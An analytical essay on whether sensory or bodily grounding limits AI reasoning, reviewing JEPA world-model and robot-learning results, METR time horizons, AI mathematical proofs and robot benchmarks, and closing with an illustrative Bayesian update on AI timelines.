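V-JEPA 2 worked in two labs that had supplied none of the training data. It picked up a cup and placed it correctly in 80 per cent of trials, and a box in 65 per cent. Octo, a model trained to imitate robot demonstrations, succeeded in 15 per cent of trials with the cup and 10 per cent with the box. Assran and colleagues also adapted Cosmos for planning and compared it with V-JEPA 2 in one lab. Cosmos took four minutes to choose each action and never completed the pick-and-place task, while V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds and succeeded in 80 per cent of trials with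 the cup and 50 per cent with the box.

This is an advantage for LeCun's approach, since a planner that has to generate video for every option is very slow. But the tests were small, with ten trials per task in each lab, and the researchers had to find a good camera position by hand and supply photos of the intermediate steps. Moving a cup is a perceptual and physical skill, so the result supports the selective-gain prediction. To have V-JEPA 2 answer questions about videos, the team connected it to a language model.

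### What AMI Labs has published

LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and now pursues this approach at his start-up, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI Labs), which has $1.03 billion in funding, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). The company states on its website that "real intelligence does not start in language" and that generative approaches "do not work well" on unpredictable sensor data.

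*H-JEPA*, published in October 2026, is one of the company's clearest results so far, and all five authors list the company as an affiliation. It stacks several JEPAs, each predicting twice as far ahead as the one below. The top level plans a rough route, and each lower level fills in the steps. In a simulated maze, a four-legged robot reached its goal in 18 per cent of trials with one level and 73 per cent with three, and planning took less computation with three. A third level worsened performance on a block-pushing task, probably because the recordings were too short to train it properly. The tests with real robot video compared plans with recordings, without using the plans to control a robot.

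The higher levels also drop unpredictable detail. In the maze, they kept the robot's position and lost the pose of its legs, which makes sense for planning a route. In another simulation, they lost track of a second object that sometimes jumped to a random place. That object did not matter to the task, but the training dropped it because it was unpredictable, and unpredictable things can be important. For example, a driver can't predict when a child will run into the road but needs to notice the child.

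French Tech Journal's *AMI + JEPA* (2026), a newsletter that follows the company, also lists October papers by people linked to AMI on financial data and robot control. It treats a larger robot model, RoboJEPA, as part of the same effort, but the RoboJEPA paper lists affiliations with Meta and Canadian research institutions, not AMI. *H-JEPA* tests navigation and handling objects, and offers no evidence on whether learning this way improves mathematics, logic or reasoning in words.

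### Learning by acting

Garrido and colleagues suggest that V-JEPA may be poor at collisions because it only observes, and that a learner may have to interact with objects. Su, LeGris and colleagues came to a similar view in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025). They trained V-JEPA on 472 hours of video from cameras worn by three young children, and it scored 50 per cent on IntPhys 2, no better than guessing. They propose adding data about the children's movements.

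That would be worth trying, but the failure has other possible causes. The footage was a tiny fraction of what a child sees, and V-JEPA 2 scored only 52 per cent in the same comparison after training on over a million hours. Infants also pose a problem for the theory that physics has to be learned by handling things. Psychologists have found signs that five-month-olds expect hidden objects to still exist, and most babies that age can't crawl. But they can turn their heads and reach, so they are not purely passive viewers.

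*Language Models Meet World Models* (Xiang, Tao and colleagues, 2023) describes an early attempt to give language models experience of acting. Software agents explored a simulated home and did chores, and the researchers turned the records into written exercises, such as planning a chore or keeping track of objects. Training on these exercises raised the language models' scores on 18 tasks by 64 per cent on average. But the models learned only from text about what the simulated agents had done, so the result also supports the view that text can convey much of what an agent learns by acting.

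### Robot data and general reasoning

*PaLM-E* (Driess, Xia and colleagues, 2023) went further by training Google's language model PaLM on images and robot data. Learning from general images and text as well as robot data made the models much better at robot tasks, but their language performance fell. The 12-billion-parameter version lost 87 per cent of its original performance on tests of generating text. The best result was a loss of about 4 per cent, in the 562-billion-parameter version. Robot data made up less than a tenth of the training mixture, so it can't explain all of the decline.

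Newer systems called vision-language-action models start from a vision-language model and learn to output movements. Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, reported in 2025 that adding a movement module in the obvious way made its models worse at carrying over what they had learned from the web. The company prevented this by stopping the module's training signal from changing the rest of the network. If learning to move improved a model's general knowledge, developers would have less reason to protect that knowledge from movement training.

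Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, compared two of the company's models with their own. They had trained JEPA predictors of up to 8 billion parameters on data from 12 types of robot, including 6,692 hours with recorded actions. These are success rates on a real arm:

| Model | Grasp | Lift | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJEPA, 8 billion parameters | 67% | 50% | 27% |
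| π₀-FAST | 22% | 12% | 40% |
| π₀.₅ | 5% | 0% | 53% |

The comparison is uneven, because RoboJEPA received a photo of the goal and the other two received written instructions. But π₀.₅'s zero on lifting is odd, because it could pick things up and put them elsewhere. Zholus and colleagues suspect that the word "lift" was rare in the data used to fine-tune it for this robot. If so, π₀.₅ could not reliably connect the word to a movement it could make, which is a failure of grounding in Harnad's sense even though the model was trained to control a body. It is built on a vision-language model, which must have learned the word from ordinary text.

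RoboJEPA's predictions improved steadily with more computing power, and only models trained with more than about 10²² operations learned to push an object towards a target. This is evidence that JEPAs can scale for robotics, but none of the experiments tested reasoning in text.

These studies therefore provide no evidence that robot data improves general reasoning. The clearest measurements, from PaLM-E, show some decline, mostly in smaller models. The studies don't rule out a benefit from much more experience of acting, since even RoboJEPA's data amounts to less than two years of one person's waking life.

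### Grounding without a body

Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, accept that a learner has to act but deny that it needs a body. They define intelligence by four properties: motivation, prediction, an understanding of causes, and learning from experience. They argue that language models can predict without grounding, but that the other three properties require it. An agent needs something outside its symbols to make one state better than another, and it learns about causes by acting and seeing what changes. They argue that a digital environment can supply all this if its rules are consistent.

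One reply uses the example of a language model that sets out to earn money online. It writes code, sells small programs, checks which products bring in the most and adjusts its plans. A person helps with things like bank transfers but contributes no ideas. The model has no camera or limbs, but it can observe the consequences of its actions.

The argument is useful because it separates interaction from sensory experience. Ma and Narayanan also respond to the objection that a bodiless agent would lack physical intuition. They accept that this may be true but deny that intelligence requires such intuition. A defender of embodiment could reject that claim, since it depends on their definition of intelligence, and they admit that other definitions could lead to other conclusions.

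Their idea of grounding is also very broad. They count human ratings of a model's answers, which nearly every chatbot has trained on, as a source of grounding. Models that run code and read the error messages would qualify too. On this account, today's leading language models are already grounded to some degree and could become more so without more images or video. That may well be right, but then the theory no longer gives a reason to expect sensory training to improve reasoning.

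### When the replies can be tested

LeCun's reply can be tested when he specifies what a JEPA should do better than a generator of the same size trained on the same data. V-JEPA 2's faster planning supports the reply, and the similar scores in *The Invisible Hand of Physics* count against it, though neither comparison fully matched the models. Repeating the matched pretraining experiments with a JEPA loss on video would make the reply relevant to the prediction of broad gains. *Scalable Visual Pretraining for Language Intelligence* reports a similar experiment with pages of scientific papers, but its gains probably came from accurate notation.

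The claim about action can be tested in a similar way. One model could choose its own actions in a simulated or digital environment, while a second trained on recordings of all the first model's actions and observations. If the first then reasoned better in text than the second, acting itself would have helped. If they reasoned equally well, the benefit would come from the information, as Chalmers would expect.

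Some versions of the theory rule out any such test. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) describes a view on which the limits of a biological body are "constitutive of" intelligence. If having a body is part of what intelligence means, a system without one wouldn't count as intelligent no matter how many theorems it proved. The paper's preferred view is the more moderate claim that embodiment provides cognitive structures that training on language alone can't. Researchers could test this claim if someone identified a task that requires those structures.

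Defenders of a theory can also protect it by adding a new requirement after each failure. When images do not produce a broad gain, they can say the model should have predicted video. When generators get the physics wrong, the models should have predicted representations instead. JEPAs do predict representations, and they scored close to chance on IntPhys 2, so defenders can reply that perhaps they need actions or more levels. Each suggestion is a reasonable research proposal, and Meta's researchers deserve credit for building a test that their own model failed. But if defenders can always add another requirement, the theory makes no prediction until they say which result would count against it.

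## What the record implies for timelines that rest on embodiment

Some people expect general AI to take a long time because machines lack senses and bodies. Their argument can be written as three premises and a conclusion:

1. General intelligence needs sensory or bodily grounding.
2. Current training does not supply that grounding.
3. Supplying it will take decades.
4. So general AI is decades away.

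LeCun argues that intelligence needs grounding and that language models lack it. In an interview reported by Yang Liang (2026) on DoNews in November, he repeated that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI. But he has also founded a company to build an alternative, so anyone who forecasts that human-level AI is decades away needs a separate argument about how hard grounding is to achieve.

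Different evidence bears on each premise. What models achieve by reasoning bears on whether intelligence needs grounding, as do the matched pretraining experiments, in which training on images had almost no effect on reasoning in plain text. Models' failures to follow a line across a page or to show a realistic collision bear on whether training supplies grounding. Progress in robotics bears on how long the remaining work will take.

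The first two premises are hard to defend together, because good reasoning by ungrounded models counts against the need for grounding.

### Time horizons

If models without proper grounding are approaching a ceiling, their progress should slow down. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks progress by comparing models with skilled people on software tasks. Its original method assumes a simple relation between the length of a task and a model's chance of completing it:

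log(odds of success) = a − b · log t

Here t is how long the task takes a person, and METR fits a and b to each model's results. A model's time horizon is the value of t at which the model succeeds half the time. At that value the log of the odds is zero, so log t = a / b.

The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a press report that puts the horizon at about a work week, and notes that most of the human times for the new tasks are estimates.

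The trend in AI time horizons is more reliable than the exact horizon lengths. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's earlier data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would turn a 27-hour horizon into one of 12 or 62 hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes, so some of the early growth was easier to achieve than it looked. Above 30 minutes, longer tasks did get steadily harder, and the growth since March 2025 has been in that range.

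So there is no sign of a slowdown on this kind of work, but the ceiling could be higher up or apply to other kinds of work. METR also tested judgement, for instance by asking models to design new AI evaluations. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the designs useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

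Neither task involves anything to see or handle, though a defender of grounding might still blame a lack of common sense learned from experience, and could be right. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* suggests a simpler explanation. The acceleration it found was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning is easy to apply because software can check the answers. Judgement is also improving. On designing evaluations, the best models went from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in a year.

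Models also do much worse on real work than their time horizons suggest. Naam (2026, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*) used internal data from OpenAI and Google to estimate the length of task their models can complete 80 per cent of the time. Extrapolating from METR's results gave task lengths 33 times the estimate for OpenAI and 41 times the estimate for Google. Faisal gives the estimates from internal data as about 16 and 9 minutes. This gap is a good reason to doubt the shortest timelines, but it isn't evidence of a grounding bottleneck, because people do this kind of research mostly at a computer.

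### Mathematics, with and without images

In pure mathematics, AI has solved problems that had defeated human experts for decades. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and then OpenAI had released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a question open since the late 1970s. It concerns two ways of combining the numbers in a square grid. If the top row is a, b and the bottom row is c, d, they are:

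determinant = ad − bc

permanent = ad + bc

The number of terms in both formulas grows extremely fast as the grid gets larger. Mathematicians have long known shortcuts for the determinant, but the new proofs show that the permanent has no comparable shortcut using only a polynomial number of additions and multiplications. Both proofs have versions for the proof checker Lean. The Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, was also proved with AI that month.

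If current training has a ceiling, it is evidently at or above expert level in pure mathematics. But Anthropic and OpenAI train their leading models on images as well as text, so text-only models are a better test. In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind lists DeepSeekMath-V2, Gemini and GPT-5 among the systems that reached gold-medal level on International Mathematical Olympiad problems in 2025. DeepSeek built DeepSeekMath-V2 on a text-only model, whereas Gemini and GPT-5 accept images.

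The Qwen models allow closer comparisons. Their scores on competition maths show that a text-only model can be at least as good at hard mathematics as a similar model trained on images and sound, though differences in post-training may explain the text-only model's lead. These comparisons don't establish that a text-only model could have produced the proofs of late 2026.

LeCun said in Seoul in October 2026 that language models do very well at programming and mathematics because these involve predictable sequences, while most of the real world is much harder to predict, according to a Korea Herald report relayed by the Chinese site IT之家 (2026). The distinction is reasonable, but it makes the ceiling much less general. Programming and mathematics are a large part of AI research, so a ceiling that doesn't apply to them might not stop AI from helping to build its successors.

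### Einstein's falling observer

Zahavy argues that the real limit of language models is their inability to invent new scientific theories. He distinguishes deduction, which applies known rules, and induction, which finds rules in many examples, from abduction, which invents a hypothesis to explain something surprising. In his view, language models have mastered induction and are quickly mastering deduction, but cannot make the abductive "jump" that produced Einstein's general relativity.

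When Einstein began working on gravity, Newton's theory fitted almost all the data. The one known anomaly was a small shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers blamed on an undiscovered planet. A system that learns by reducing its errors would have had almost nothing to correct. Einstein imagined a person falling from a roof, for whom gravity would seem to vanish, and a physicist in a box accelerating through empty space. If the physicist lets go of several objects, the floor accelerates toward them, so they all appear to fall at the same rate. Einstein concluded that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent.

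Zahavy believes that Einstein reached this idea by simulating physical sensations. He says a language model could plausibly work out the rest of the theory from Einstein's assumptions, but could not come up with the assumptions. He proposes giving AI systems physically consistent world models, descended from systems like Genie, in which they can act. An AI could then run Einstein's experiment itself, for example by cutting the cable of a simulated lift.

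The weak point is that the key fact was already available in words and equations. In Newton's theory, an object falls with acceleration:

a = (m_g / m_i) · g

Here m_g determines how strongly gravity pulls on an object, and m_i how strongly the object resists acceleration. In the accelerating box, how fast an object seems to fall depends on neither mass, so the box looks the same as gravity only if m_g / m_i is the same for everything. Experiments had confirmed this to about one part in a billion, and someone who had only read about physics could have noticed the match. Einstein's step was to treat it as a basic principle rather than a coincidence, and it isn't clear why that would require a body.

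Einstein said that words seemed to play no role in his thinking. That is evidence about how he made the discovery, but other people might have reached it differently, and millions had felt themselves fall without thinking of it. A simulation doesn't have to involve sensations either, since a language model can write a program that calculates how objects move in an accelerating box. Such a program may work better than a video generator, because the generators tested in *Principia* often failed to make two objects move together when they should.

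Zahavy also limits his proposal to the physical sciences. He thinks mathematics needs jumps too, but that they could start from abstract structures instead of the physical world. So even if he is right, his argument gives no reason to expect a ceiling on reasoning in general.

### Robots and driverless cars

Progress in the physical world has been slower. LeCun pointed out in Seoul that nobody has built a robot that can do a task without training, or a Level 5 car, which could drive itself anywhere without human help. A teenager can learn to drive with a few hours of practice.

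Less capable driverless cars are already in wide use. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo's cars were giving more than half a million rides a week and, by Waymo's own analysis, had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The same month, California barred the cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure.

These problems are real, but they are poor evidence that AI is held back by the lack of a body. A driverless car has cameras, acts on the world and senses the results, so it is embodied in the sense used here. If it can't cope with roadworks, it must lack something other than a body. And if a body were the main route to general intelligence, cars and robots should reason better than language models. Instead, robot developers increasingly use language models for reasoning.

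In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), such models controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, a head camera and three-fingered hands. Each model practised a task five times, kept only the notes and code it had written, and then attempted the task in ten new scenes. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 attempts over ten tasks, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 43.

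Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation test. GPT-6.2 Astra was also perfect at playing a given tune on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. But in 90 attempts to load a dishwasher, the models got only five dishes into the rack, and no laundry attempt ended with anything in the washing machine.

Tests on real robots show rapid improvement from a low level. The Chinese outlet 量子位 (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 41.2 per cent of trials on 16 tasks with a two-armed robot, up from 19.6 per cent for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. The newer model also unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 previous trials. In a proof of concept that Google DeepMind announced in November 2026, a humanoid running its Gemini Robotics 2.5 models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96 per cent success.

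Robot evaluation company Playground, in *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), combines many benchmarks into one rating. A system rated d points above another has these odds of outscoring it on the same benchmark:

odds = 10^(d/400)

The leading system's odds of beating π₀, the best model in October 2024, doubled about every five months for two years, then about every five weeks from September 2026. Yet on one real-robot benchmark, the best language model fully completed only one in ten of the hardest tasks, and each success took about 30 minutes and cost $115. Playground calculates that it would complete about nine in ten within a year if the recent pace continues, but only a quarter at the earlier pace. The faster forecast is based on only three months of data.

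Playground also found that language models that are better at coding are usually better at controlling robots, with a rank correlation of 0.81 across 21 models. Stronger models tend to be better at most things, so coding may not be the cause. The newest models controlled robots better than their coding scores predict, and Playground suggests that developers fine-tuned them for it. Still, these models control robots by writing code, so a skill learned largely from text is useful for physical work.

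Language models seem to lack mainly skilled movement. The Chinese outlet 新智元 describes a simulated contest in which four language models beat specialised robot models at following instructions and understanding space, but lost to one of the robot models at jobs like pouring and opening doors. One model recognised a pot but gripped it awkwardly until it was prompted to hold the handles. Anthropic likewise found that language models mostly fail when they drive a robot's joints directly, but can complete real tasks when they supervise a controller trained for movement.

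It is also hard to predict which senses a physical skill needs. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of humanoid tests said he had expected inserting a key and spreading peanut butter to require a sense of force. Robots learned both using only cameras and many demonstrations.

The work may still take decades, especially for a robot that is cheap, quick and safe enough for an ordinary home. But success rates that double in two months make it hard to be confident that it will take that long.

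### A worked update

Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of how much the evidence should change someone's mind. Let H be the claim that general AI must wait for much better sensory or bodily grounding, and let E be the finding that training on images added almost nothing to reasoning in text. Then:

P(H | E) = P(H) · P(E | H) / [P(H) · P(E | H) + P(not H) · P(E | not H)]

Suppose Anna starts out undecided, with P(H) = 0.5. She thinks the finding had a probability of 0.2 if there is a grounding bottleneck and 0.8 if there isn't:

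0.5 × 0.2 / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.20

Ben agrees with her except that he considers passive images a weak test, perhaps because he thinks a learner has to act. He would not have been surprised to see no gain even with a bottleneck, so he sets P(E | H) at 0.6:

0.5 × 0.6 / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.43

The probabilities are invented, but they illustrate that much of the disagreement is about how good the test was. Because Ben thinks the test was weak, a positive result should also have changed his mind less. If images had clearly improved reasoning, Anna's belief in a bottleneck would have risen to 0.80, but Ben's only to 0.67. People can't dismiss the negative result as a weak test if they would have accepted a positive one as proof of grounding.

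The results on mathematics and time horizons should lower both numbers further. If Ben thinks reasoning this strong was half as likely with a bottleneck as without one, his belief in the bottleneck falls from 0.43 to 0.27. He should make this adjustment only once, because the proofs and the time horizons both mostly reflect work with checkable answers.

### Cognitive work and physical work

A lower belief in the bottleneck doesn't translate directly into a shorter timeline, because general AI could be slow to arrive for other reasons, such as the weak judgement that METR found. The chance that it is decades away is:

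P(decades) = P(H) · q + P(not H) · r

Here q is the chance of a delay of decades if there is a bottleneck, and r is the chance if there isn't. Take q = 0.5 and r = 0.1, again only for illustration, and leave out the further update for mathematics:

| Case | Belief in a bottleneck | Chance that general AI is decades away |
|---|---|---|
| Before the evidence | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Anna, who thinks images were a good test | 0.20 | 0.18 |
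| Ben, who thinks they were a weak test | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| General AI must also do physical work | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The last row assumes a different definition of "general AI". If the term means a system that can do nearly all the work people do at a computer, whether it needs better grounding is an open question, and the evidence on reasoning is directly relevant. If the system must also load dishwashers and repair pipes, it has to sense and act much better than today's robots. Skill at mathematical proofs is then weak evidence about the bottleneck, and the forecast depends almost entirely on how fast robotics improves.

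In this example, changing the definition matters more than the whole disagreement between Anna and Ben. So it is a mistake to use robots' trouble with laundry as evidence that AI is decades away from doing research or writing software. A forecaster who is talking about physical work could be right that AI is decades away from doing it, even if AI takes over most office work much sooner.

AI that is good at research could also speed up robotics. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises a METR assessment of Anthropic, which estimated that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025 (range roughly 1.3 to 3 times). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research, although Anthropic redacted some of the evidence. Better software would help robots only up to a point, because developers would still have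 to build the machines and test them in real homes. But a forecast of decades is probably too long if it assumes that robotics will advance only as fast as human researchers can manage.
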